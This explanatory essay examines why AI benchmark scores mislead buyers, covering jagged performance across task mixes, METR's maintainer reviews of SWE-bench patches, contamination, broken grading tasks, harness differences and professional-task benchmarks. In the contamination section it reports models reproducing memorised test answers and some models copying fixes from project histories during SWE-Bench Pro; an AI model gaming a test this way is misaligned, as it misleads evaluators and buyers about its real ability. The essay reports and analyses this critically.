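Researchers call performance "jagged" when it is excellent on one task and poor on a similar one. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy applied the word to AI models, and a field experiment with management consultants made it popular among economists. Gans (2026) explains in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* that if a firm buys a system based on benchmark scores, its losses are larger than those on the benchmark exactly when the tasks it uses the system for most are those the system handles worst.

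The arithmetic behind this is short. Divide work into types, and for each type $i$ let $l_i$ be the model's error rate, $b_i$ the type's share of the benchmark and $w_i$ its share of the firm's work. The average error rate is $\sum b_i l_i$ on the benchmark and $\sum w_i l_i$ at the firm, so the gap between them is

$$\sum_i w_i l_i - \sum_i b_i l_i = \sum_i (w_i - b_i)\, l_i$$

Take an insurance office with three types of job.

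| Type of job | Model's error rate | Share of benchmark | Share of the office's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine letters | 2% | 60% | 20% |
| Claim forms | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Disputed claims | 40% | 10% | 50% |

On the benchmark, the model gets 1.2 + 3 + 4 = 8.2% of tasks wrong. In the office, it gets 0.4 + 3 + 20 = 23.4% wrong, nearly three times as many, although its error rate on each type of job is the same.

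The gap can also be written as a covariance, a measure of whether two quantities tend to be high together:

$$\sum_i (w_i - b_i)\, l_i = \operatorname{Cov}_b\!\left(\frac{w_i}{b_i},\, l_i\right)$$

The subscript means that the averages use the benchmark's shares. The ratio $w_i/b_i$ compares how common a type of task is in the office with how common it is on the benchmark. It is 1/3 for letters, 1 for forms and 5 for disputed claims. Its average under the benchmark's shares is always 1, so the covariance reduces to the difference between the office and benchmark averages. The model does worse in the office because the ratio is highest for disputed claims, where its errors are concentrated.

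In this form, "the tasks it uses most" means the tasks that make up a larger share of the firm's work than of the benchmark, and the size of that difference matters. If disputed claims made up 90% of both an office's work and the benchmark, there would be no gap, because the model's poor performance on them would already show in a low score. There is also no gap if the model is equally reliable at every task, whatever the two mixes are.

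A model can also do better at a firm than on the benchmark. An office whose work is 80% letters, 15% forms and 5% disputed claims would see an error rate of 5.1%, compared with 8.2% on the benchmark. A manager there who rejected the model because of its score would also be making a mistake, though a less visible one.

A benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to a model's error rate in a firm with a different mix of tasks. It is a better guide to how models rank. If one model beats another on every type of task, it has the better average whatever the mix. The order can change only when each model is better at some type of task. Suppose a rival makes errors on 8% of letters, 12% of forms and 20% of disputed claims. Its error rate is higher than the original model's on the benchmark, at 10.4% against 8.2%, but much lower in the first office, at 15.2% against 23.4%. Such reversals are most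 likely between models of similar overall strength.

Trends in benchmark scores can mislead in the same way. If the first model's successor halves the errors on letters and forms but is no better at disputed claims, its benchmark error rate falls by a quarter, from 8.2% to 6.1%. Its error rate in the office falls from 23.4% to 21.7%, a change the staff might not notice.

This assumes that disputed claims are as hard on the benchmark as they are in the office. If the office's claims also require phone calls to a former colleague, as the merger example would, the error rate on disputed claims will be higher than it was on the benchmark, and that difference adds to the 15 points.

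### Why the gap might usually go against the firm

The formula does not determine which way the gap will go, but an earlier theoretical model gives a reason to expect it to be unfavourable. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) places all possible tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The right answer to each task is a number, represented by the height of a path above the line. The path is a Brownian motion (a continuous random walk), so the right answers to two tasks a distance $d$ apart differ by a random amount with variance $d$. Neighbouring tasks therefore usually have similar answers, but even a small step can change the answer unexpectedly.

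The AI system knows the right answer at scattered "knowledge points", which fall on the line at random. For any other task it draws a straight line between the known answers on either side, which is the best guess anyone could make from them. At a distance $d$ into a gap of length $X$, the expected squared error is

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{d\,(X-d)}{X}$$

This is zero at both ends of the gap, $X/4$ in the middle and $X/6$ on average, so answers are worse on average in longer gaps.

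Gans compares the knowledge points to the pylons of a bridge whose planks sag between them. Suppose the spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres, so the average span is 5 metres. Someone who walks across spends 20% of the way on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. It also explains why passengers find buses fuller than the bus company's average, since fuller buses carry more of the passengers.

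A benchmark that tests each region of the task space once is like the engineer's list, and a firm's staff are like the walkers. If the firm can tolerate an average span of up to 6 metres, the engineer's average is within that limit but the walkers' average is above it, so a firm relying on the benchmark would go ahead when it shouldn't. The gap grows as the spans become more irregular, because the walkers' average is $1 + CV^2$ times the engineer's, where $CV$ is the standard deviation of the spans divided by their mean. For the bridge, this factor is 1 + 0.6² = 1.36. For knowledge points that fall at random, it is exactly 2, so a benchmark of this kind would show half the error that users meet.

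Better models do not remove the discrepancy. Doubling the number of pylons in the same pattern cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The walker's average falls to 3.4 metres, comfortably within the firm's limit, so this firm should now adopt. But the engineer's average also falls, to 2.5 metres, so the ratio between the two is still 1.36. Gans proves that when knowledge points are random, scaling, by which he means any improvement that makes the points denser, lowers the error but does not change its relative unevenness. A firm with stricter requirements would therefore have the same problem that the first firm had before the improvement.

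### What a map of the weak spots is worth

In the paper, the benefit of using the AI system on a task, compared with doing without it, is $1 - \sigma^2/q$, where $\sigma^2$ is the amount of error on the task and $q$ is the amount at which the benefit disappears. Careful, high-stakes work has a low $q$, so a smaller error is enough to remove the benefit.

On the original bridge with $q = 1$, a user who must rely on the system for every task or none would face an average error of 6.8/6 = 1.13 and a benefit of −0.13 per task by using it, so is better off without it. With 10% more pylons, the benefit would still be slightly negative. A user with a perfect map would rely on the system over the whole short span and the first 1.2 metres from each end of the long one, which together make up 43% of all tasks. This user's average benefit would be 0.24 per task, counting those done without AI.

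A developer would have to add about 50% more pylons to give the blind user as much. In this example, a map is worth more than a modest improvement in the average but less than a doubling, which would give the blind user 0.43. A map becomes less useful as the system improves, because there are fewer bad spots to avoid. Gans finds that a map helps most when a system is almost good enough to trust with everything.

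In practice, a firm doesn't know in advance which tasks a system does well, so its staff have to find out by trial. They learn quickly when the work is a narrow routine with standard forms, and slowly when every job is different. They can also keep relying on conclusions that are out of date. If an office learned last year never to use AI for disputed claims, it won't discover that a new version handles them well until someone deliberately tries it.

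### Do real tasks behave like the bridge?

Placing tasks on a line is a simplification, since jobs differ in subject, length, format and much else. Gans shows that the basic effect still holds in more dimensions. Long gaps become large empty regions, and a task chosen at random is still more likely to land in a large region than in a small one. The exact factor of $1 + CV^2$ in the error may not hold, because it depends on how errors grow inside a region.

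A more doubtful assumption is that use is spread evenly across tasks. The walker steps on every metre of the bridge equally often, but a firm does some jobs a thousand times a month and others never. If 80% of the traffic crosses the short spans, the average span underfoot is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2 metres, and the engineer's 5 is too pessimistic. Common office work may well resemble the short spans, because people often write about ordinary tasks, which puts many examples in the training data, and developers have good reason to improve performance on the tasks most customers do. But the training data are least likely to contain a firm's own products, procedures and exceptions. The later paper's abstract doesn't specify which tasks firms use the system for most, only that the gap depends on whether the system handles those tasks badly.

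Real benchmarks do not test each region once, either. Those that Wang and colleagues examined are concentrated in programming, where developers have also worked hard, so their scores would overstate a model's performance on a firm's tasks even more than in the paper. Academic benchmarks often understate it, because their designers look for questions that models fail. A low score on Humanity's Last Exam does not imply that a model will get most of an office's letters wrong. Whether an academic benchmark's scores are too high or too low has to be measured, and the answer will differ from firm to firm.

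The size of the gap depends on how much error rates vary. The broadest data on this come from Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They gave 41 language models realistic examples of more than 6,000 O*NET tasks that consist at least partly of text, and people with experience of each job judged whether a manager would accept the result without edits. Across 60,000 judgements, these judges said yes 60% of the time. The share ranged from 49.8% for legal work to 69.0% for the written part of installation, maintenance and repair.

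By these figures, a firm that did only legal work would see failures on about 50% of its tasks and a repair firm on 31%, compared with the 40% suggested by the average. A shift of about ten points matters, but it is smaller than the 15 points in the insurance example and requires a firm that does only one kind of work. Part of the shift may come from the judges, if lawyers judge more strictly than mechanics. Differences in task length add little, as the success rate was about 6.6 points lower for a task that takes people ten times as long.

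That does not make the insurance example unrealistic. The figures for each field average over 41 models and over tasks ranging from standard letters to difficult judgements, which smooths out differences between models and between tasks. Jaggedness in Gans's sense is a difference in how well a model does tasks that look alike, and most of it would be within these fields. The data do suggest that knowing a firm's industry is a poor substitute for knowing its tasks.

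Mertens and colleagues also have evidence on whether performance becomes more even across tasks as models improve. Leading models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% to 70% between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. The odds of failure were lower for the leading models of 2025 than for those of 2023 and 2024, by nearly the same proportion on short and long tasks. This is roughly what Gans's account of scaling would predict, at least for differences in task length. But models with more than 100 billion parameters beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks, so increasing model size alone made performance more uneven.

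### Scores by task category

The remedy that Gans proposes is for providers to report performance by category of task, so that each organisation can weight the results by its own use. The earlier paper gives the formula. If a model scores $s_d$ in category $d$, and the category makes up a share $w_d$ of the firm's work, the score that matters to the firm is

$$S_{\text{firm}} = \sum_d w_d\, s_d$$

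Using the same published success rates of 98%, 90% and 60%, the first insurance office gets 76.6% and the letter-writing office gets 94.9%, and neither has to run a test. A firm could also give more weight to categories where mistakes are expensive, but choosing such weights is harder for a benchmark that many firms share. Gans suggests that when nobody knows the weights, evaluators should at least publish a measure of spread, such as the score in the weakest tenth of categories. A buyer would then know that the average may not apply, but not how far off it might be.

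Category scores would also change which improvements developers have reason to make. A developer who can add one pylon to the bridge could put it in the middle of the 2-metre span, leaving spans of 1, 1 and 8 metres, or in the middle of the 8-metre span, leaving 2, 4 and 4. The engineer's average falls from 5 to 3.3 metres either way, so a developer who cares about the headline score has no reason to prefer either. The walker's average falls from 6.8 to only 6.6 metres with the first choice, but to 3.6 with the second.

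The scheme also requires the firm to know its task mix. Most firms know how many people they employ in each department but not how many disputed claims those people handle compared with simple ones. Gans suggests using usage logs to find out. These are a good record of what staff ask an AI system to do, but if staff have learned not to use it for disputed claims, few of those claims will appear in the logs. A sample of all the work, whether or not it was done with AI, would be safer.

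Each category also needs enough tasks. If a benchmark of 500 tasks had the proportions in the insurance example, only 50 would be disputed claims. The overall score would have a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, but the first office's reweighted score would have a standard error of 3.5 points, because half of its weight rests on those 50 tasks. Finer categories increase the error. The 220 GDPval tasks that Wang and colleagues mapped have the widest coverage of any benchmark in their study, but they span 44 occupations, so each occupation has only five tasks. A success rate of 50% on five tasks has a standard error of 22 points. Coarser categories reduce the error, but they combine easy and hard jobs, which is the problem reweighting was supposed to solve.

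The categories must also group tasks by how models fail. A "human resources" category would combine the merger task with drafting job advertisements, and its score would be a poor guide to either. If Barres and colleagues are right, a useful table would separate tasks where the facts are provided from tasks where someone has to find them, but few benchmarks have enough of the second kind to report a score for it.

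If a benchmark leaves out a type of work, a firm cannot correct for this by reweighting, because there is no score to reweight. A law firm that wanted separate scores for contracts, litigation and tax would have to write its own tasks or divide up the roughly 60 legal examples that Wang and colleagues found, which are scattered across benchmarks with different graders and harnesses.

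## Does a passing score mean the work is good enough to use?

Separate scores for each category would show a firm how often a model passes each kind of task, but a patch can pass every test and still not be worth keeping. In public software projects, maintainers read each proposed change, called a pull request (PR), and either merge it into the project or send it back. SWE-bench Verified uses tests in place of their judgement. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that maintainers who reviewed the patches would have refused roughly half of the AI-written ones that passed.

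### What the maintainers accepted

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects. Together, they could judge 95 of its 500 tasks. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, four from Anthropic and OpenAI's GPT-5, without being told who or what had written each patch. METR asked them to review as they normally would, except that they should ignore missing tests. That exception favoured the models, as did METR's removal of leftover debugging files.

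Reviewers differ in taste, so METR also measured how often these maintainers would reject work that had previously been accepted. It mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so if the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 50%.

Patches that failed the tests counted as refused. On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the automatic score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps together imply the rates behind them. If $A$ is the average automatic score and $M$ the unadjusted acceptance rate, then

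$$A - M = 34.9, \qquad A - \frac{M}{0.68} = 24.2$$

which gives $M \approx 23$ and $A \approx 58$. Out of 100 tasks, the models passed the tests on about 58, and the maintainers would have merged about 23 of those patches, or 33 after allowing for how strict they were with human work. By this arithmetic they would refuse about 42% of passing patches after the adjustment, a little less than METR's "roughly half", and about 60% before it.

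The maintainers' acceptance rate for human patches is the weakest part of the calculation. It is based on 47 patches, so it has a standard error of about 7 points, which METR's margin of error doesn't include. If the true rate were 55%, the gap would be about 16 points, and if it were 81%, about 30. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

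The tests may also have failed some patches that the maintainers would have merged. METR had maintainers review 31 failed patches on 27 tasks and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid fix. However, OpenAI's audit found serious flaws in about 16% of the whole benchmark. If models failed all of those flawed tasks and maintainers would have merged half of those patches, the gap would shrink by eight points. Some of the gap would remain even if the yardstick were also set at 55%.

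The gap was 18 points for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, 23 for the documentation tool Sphinx and 43 for the testing tool pytest. A firm can't correct a published score by subtracting a standard amount, because the right amount depends on who will review the work.

### Why maintainers refuse code that passes

The maintainers gave a main reason for each refusal. Some patches didn't properly fix the fault and others broke something else, so the tests had missed real errors. Most of the other refusals were about quality, such as long-winded code or code that ignored the project's conventions.

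*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical quality problem. The task was to create one function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning that a program prints. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the others directly to the screen's error channel. If a programmer later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of these warnings will go there. A test that compares what the program prints today cannot catch this, because the text is the same whether or not every line goes through the function.

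METR's *Research Update* (2025), a smaller study from the year before, found even less usable work. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the human contributors' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of its patches and judged that none could be merged as they stood. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own and three had poor documentation. The tasks were much larger than those in SWE-bench Verified, with human solutions of over 500 lines against about 17, and METR's staff knew they were reading an AI's work.

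A patch that a maintainer would not merge may still save time. METR estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to finish each of the four patches that passed, on tasks that took the original developers 1.3 hours on average. This estimate is rough and covers only four patches.

In the later study, METR also cautions that each model had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks that better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. It objects to reading a score of 60% as meaning that a model can resolve 60% of real problems without help, but it does not say that benchmarks are uninformative or that people should stop using them to compare models.

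### Ranking and trend under human review

METR also expressed both standards as time horizons, here the length of task that a model completes half the time.

| Model | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
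| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The maintainers also preferred the model with the highest score, but GPT-5 fell from second place on the benchmark to joint last in their judgment. METR found its code quality substantially weaker than the Anthropic models'. METR's time horizon estimates are rough, because most tasks in the benchmark are of similar length and it had to extrapolate. Still, a firm choosing between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on test results would probably have picked GPT-5, whose code needed more repair.

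The evidence that the gap between the automatic score and acceptance is widening is weak. Acceptance rose more slowly than the score by 9.6 points a year, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference could easily be due to chance. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the score.

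Even if the gap really did widen by 9.6 points a year, that doesn't show that progress on the test fails to raise acceptance. Applied to the yearly gains, the arithmetic used for the averages implies that the automatic score rose by about 28 points a year and adjusted acceptance by about 18. If maintainers had always accepted the same 58% of passing patches, a 28-point rise in the score would have raised acceptance by 16 points, and the gap would have widened by 12 points a year, which is more than METR observed. The data are therefore compatible with passing patches being as good in 2025 as in 2024, or slightly better.

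*Are LLMs not getting better?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues from the same data that models had not improved at programming for over a year, because a flat line fits the acceptance rates better than a steady rise. Five models are too few to support this conclusion, and the maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches also count against it. Claude Opus 4 had only a few more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its rejected patches were just badly written, whereas the older model's had failed the tests.

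### Newer models

The closest thing to a repeat with 2026 models is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 projects wrote its 150 tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each task. For every task, they listed the requirements a patch must meet before they would accept it, along with less important points of quality. Programs and a model judge apply the list, so no maintainer reads the patches. A patch that fails any essential requirement gets zero, and the others get a weighted share of the points. In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks.

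These figures aren't comparable with METR's, because Cognition looked for hard tasks, but FrontierCode does offer another way to rank models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists six models' scores on the hardest 100 tasks in a revised version, FrontierCode 1.1, and on DeepSWE, another coding benchmark. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was second on DeepSWE, 0.3 points behind GPT-6 Astra, but last on FrontierCode, ten points behind Claude Fable 5. The rank correlation between the two lists is −0.2. That means little with only six models, all within seven points of each other on DeepSWE, but it is a reason not to choose among current models using a single coding test.

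Studies of real projects suggest that merged code isn't always good either. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by AI agents and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same projects. If 10% of human merges needed a fix, that would mean about 15% of the agents' did. The same agent supplied the fix in seven cases out of ten. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged patches that agents had written to make software faster, and found that nine brought no significant gain or made it slower. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), based on 717 cases, argues that merge decisions depend on how a project runs its reviews as well as on the agent. An acceptance rate is a closer measure of usefulness than a test score, but reviewers still decide before anyone has relied on the code.

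### When the answers are in the training data

A score can also be an inaccurate measure of the skill being tested, which is a separate problem from whether the work is useful. The best-known cause is contamination, where test answers appear in the training data and the model may pass just by reproducing them.

This was one of OpenAI's two reasons for dropping SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google over as many as 15 turns to find out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce details of some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from deleted code word for word, and GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for a Django task from a fragment of its description.

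OpenAI had become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible. In one, the tests require a setting called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included the fact that Django had added this setting in about version 4.1. Tests that require undisclosed details are unfair to a solver that relies only on the description, so memory helps most on those tasks. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, and the best score had risen by 6 points in the preceding six months. Memory could have produced a rise of that size, though this doesn't prove that it did.

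One way to check a score is to write new tasks of the same kind. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. OpenAI then built a version from vulnerabilities of the previous three months, on which Astra scored 39% and Sol 5.5%. Contamination may not explain the whole drop, because the newer vulnerabilities may be harder to exploit. Astra still ranked first, but the old scores were much too high as a guide to how either model would do on new vulnerabilities, and they greatly understated Astra's lead.

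Contamination distorts score levels and trends the most. It raises scores, and it tends to raise them more over time as copies of the answers spread. It also distorts rankings when one developer's training data contain more of the answers than another's.

Models can also find answers during the test. Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, after finding that some models had copied fixes from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. This problem is simpler to fix. Epoch AI, for example, runs SWE-bench Verified without network access and deletes each project's later history.

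### Faulty tasks

When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, but it withdrew that recommendation less than five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated pass first flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents with access to the code then examined these under a researcher's supervision, and five software engineers separately reviewed each one. The agents' review found 200 broken tasks and the engineers found 249, so OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

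Some of the broken tasks reject good work because the tests require details that the instructions never mention, while others accept bad work. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, found that lenient tests were the most common fault. In one task, users of a web forum should be able to register with an invitation and no email address. Both tests supply an email address anyway, so a program that still requires one would pass.

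If 30% of the tasks are broken and a model scores 80.3%, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, since the sound tasks can contribute no more than 70 percentage points. Those passes may be due to lenient tests, lucky guesses or memorized answers, and the score doesn't show which.

OpenAI's earlier audit of SWE-bench Verified examined only tasks that a model had often failed, so it was bound to find mostly correct solutions being unfairly rejected. METR's maintainers reviewed tasks that models had passed, which is where overly lenient tests show up. The two studies found opposite faults in the same grader, so it is hard to say whether the true level of performance is above or below the score without knowing how common each fault is.

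In October 2026, Epoch AI began publishing reviews of benchmarks, as Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief*. It labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed". Later that month, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* the results for another eight benchmarks. One was "Verified", three were "Flawed", and four had published too little information for a verdict. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* gives no verdict on that benchmark for the same reason, so outsiders have not yet been able to check the best available test of mergeable code. Eight benchmarks are too few to show how common faults are, but a buyer would be wise to look for such a review before relying on a leaderboard.

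### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, reports that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The same model scored 99.9% with a harness that keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. The higher score also cost less to get, about $19,000 against $26,000. Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness even with reasoning turned off.

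News reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had made this mistake. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%. That is still a large improvement, especially as every leading model had scored below 1% when the test came out, according to Buntz (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*.

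OpenAI has a reasonable defence of the second harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. With the two settings on, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Customers who use ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding agent get these settings, so the higher score is more realistic for them. ARC Prize replied that official scores use one standard approach to keep the comparison fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

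Both are right, but for different buyers. A firm buying a finished product should look at scores for that product with its own harness. A firm that plans to build its own software around a model learns more from scores in the shared harness, unless it intends to use the finished product's settings. Neither firm should compare one company's result in a tuned harness with another's in the standard one. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in the standard harness, and Sol scored 7.8%. Sol came out ahead with OpenAI's settings, though on the public games, and Opus 5 later cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. Harnesses change the scores so much that the ranking depends on who has tuned one most recently.

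Changes to a benchmark's testing software can also distort trends in scores. Epoch AI upgraded its software for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, and scores rose significantly. It reran key models, and its main chart now shows only results from the new version. If the chart mixed results from both versions, some of the apparent improvement in newer models would come from the upgrade.

Smaller choices can also determine which model ranks higher when scores are close. OpenAI reports each model's best score at any reasoning setting. TNW reports that OpenAI also changed several published figures after Astra's launch. The score it listed for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on a mathematics benchmark went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%, and OpenAI attributed most such variation to ordinary differences between test runs. A lead of two or three points on a table like this is therefore weak evidence that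 one model is better than another.

### When errors leave the ranking alone

Defenders of benchmarks can answer that such faults mostly affect all models alike, so the scores may be wrong while the order is right. A simple calculation shows when this holds. Let $p$ be the share of tasks on which a model's work is really good, $a$ the share of bad work that the grader passes and $b$ the share of good work that it fails. The score is then

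$$S = p(1-b) + (1-p)\,a = a + (1-a-b)\,p$$

Suppose the grader passes 30% of bad work ($a$) and fails 5% of good work ($b$). A model that does good work on 40% of tasks scores 56%, and one that does good work on 60% scores 69%. Both scores are too high, and the 20-point lead shrinks to 13, but the better model still comes first. As long as $a$ and $b$ are the same for every model and add up to less than 1, these errors don't change the order of the models, but they make it harder to tell a real difference between close models from noise.

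The argument fails when the errors favour one model. Suppose the weaker model has seen many of the answers, so that the grader passes 60% of its bad work. The weaker model then scores 74% and moves ahead. A harness tuned for one model has a similar effect. So does a grader that ignores style when the models differ in style, as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 did. Averaging over many benchmarks gives some protection, but little against an advantage that a model has on all of them.

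Forecasters also need a benchmark's error rates to stay the same over time. Suppose a model and its successors all do good work on half of the tasks, and 95% of that good work passes. If the share of their bad work that passes grows from 10% to 30% as answers leak into the training data, the score rises from 52.5% to 62.5%, which looks like steady progress on a chart.

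## Do tests built from professional tasks give a better signal?

Tests built from professional tasks give better evidence about the kinds of work they contain, but none of them shows how much of a firm's work a model can do. These benchmarks take their tasks from paid jobs, and some have professionals judge the results, so a high score is better evidence of usable work than a software patch passing its tests. But the best models' scores vary widely between benchmarks. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three of them for Epoch AI in February 2026, when the top score was 74% on GDPval, 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. A manager who had seen only one of these scores might have planned to hand AI most office work or none of it, depending on the benchmark.

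### Comparing a model's work with a professional's

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 mostly digital occupations with large total wages, chosen from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, 30 for each occupation. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and a professional's finished work.

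In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote for a prospective client. The model gets the client's request and a price spreadsheet. It has to search the web for the World Health Organization standards the quote must meet, then produce an Excel file. An expert from the same occupation compares this file with a professional's, without being told which is which, and picks the better one or calls it a tie. The usual headline score is the share of comparisons the model wins or ties. Experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. They could sometimes guess which file came from a model, because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

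OpenAI says the average task takes seven hours, but a few very long tasks raise the average. Half of the tasks in the full set take a professional four hours or less.

Many buyers will first see GDPval results from Artificial Analysis, which runs its own version of the test. This version uses only the 220 public tasks, and a model judge compares the models' work with each other's rather than with a professional's. The scores can therefore rank models but can't show how often any of them matches a person.

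*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects that freelancers had already finished. Most came from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, who sold the researchers the original brief, the input files and the finished product. The projects took the freelancers 28.9 hours on average, though half took 11.5 hours or less.

For one project, a client wanted to see an engagement ring with a different stone. The freelancer received a photograph and a table of measurements, and had to deliver a 3D model of the new ring and realistic images of it in rose and yellow gold. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced a much better ring than earlier models had. But the prongs that hold the stone were crudely rounded, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* concludes that a client would not accept the result as finished work.

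Three evaluators vote on whether each AI version meets the brief as well as the freelancer's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects in which the AI version wins a majority. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. This is not much better than GDPval's 71%, because nearly all the work was unacceptable. If two evaluators each approved 3% of projects at random, they would still agree 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). It is more reassuring that the researchers audited every AI version the evaluators had approved. An evaluation took 11 minutes on average, which is enough to reject an eight-second video when the client asked for eight minutes, but may not be enough to judge work that looks professional.

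The low scores also made it hard to rank models at first. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects and the next two completed 2.1%, a difference of one project. To separate models that nearly always fail, evaluators also compare two AI versions of a project and say which is closer to acceptable. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* labels the benchmark "Not enough info". Only ten of the projects are public, which protects the rest from contamination but leaves outsiders little to check.

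### Checking results against a list or a program

Expert judges are slow and expensive, so other work benchmarks replace them. APEX-Agents, from the AI data company Mercor, has 480 tasks written by investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. One task is to decide whether information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under the EU's privacy law. The folder the model works in contains details of the breach and articles about the law, but also privacy laws from outside the EU and files on an unrelated client. The model has no web access. About 90% of the tasks require a written answer, which a model judge checks against a rubric, a list of points the answer should contain.

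The irrelevant files make this folder more like an office computer than GDPval's attachments are, but it is still much tidier than a company's files. *WorkWorlds* (2026) points out that each set of files in APEX-Agents represents a project, not a company. Nothing in the set is dated, and every task draws on the same material, whereas two employees of a real firm can usually see different material.

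Agents' Last Exam goes further and avoids judges wherever possible. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built it with more than 250 experts and collected 1,490 tasks in 55 fields. In one example, the model must rebuild an existing computer game in RPGMaker XP. The grader then feeds the same sequence of moves into both versions and compares the maps, characters and events. Many tasks also have a condition that the work must meet to earn any points. For example, instructions for a cutting machine score zero if the tool would crash into something, however accurate the rest of the part would be.

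This makes the grading consistent, but it also limits what the test can include. Sun and colleagues say they would reject the task "design an RPG game with monsters" because there is no correct answer to compare the result with. Yet that task is much closer to what a client would ask for than an exact copy of an existing game.

The public tasks fall into three tiers, and the scores are easy to confuse. In June 2026, agents got full marks on an average of less than 1% of tasks in the hardest tier, and the best agent did so on one task in 38. That tier consists of tasks on which most agents score zero, so a result near zero was almost guaranteed. Across all three tiers, the best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, got full marks on 24.0% of tasks.

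In September 2026 OpenAI published a score of 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI doesn't say which measure it used, but the score probably includes partial credit, so it doesn't mean that the share of completed tasks had more than doubled in three months. OpenAI's table also gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 48.7%. Sun and colleagues had found that Fable 5 got full marks on only 22.0% of tasks, but its average in June comes to roughly 40% with partial credit.

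### A simulated working day

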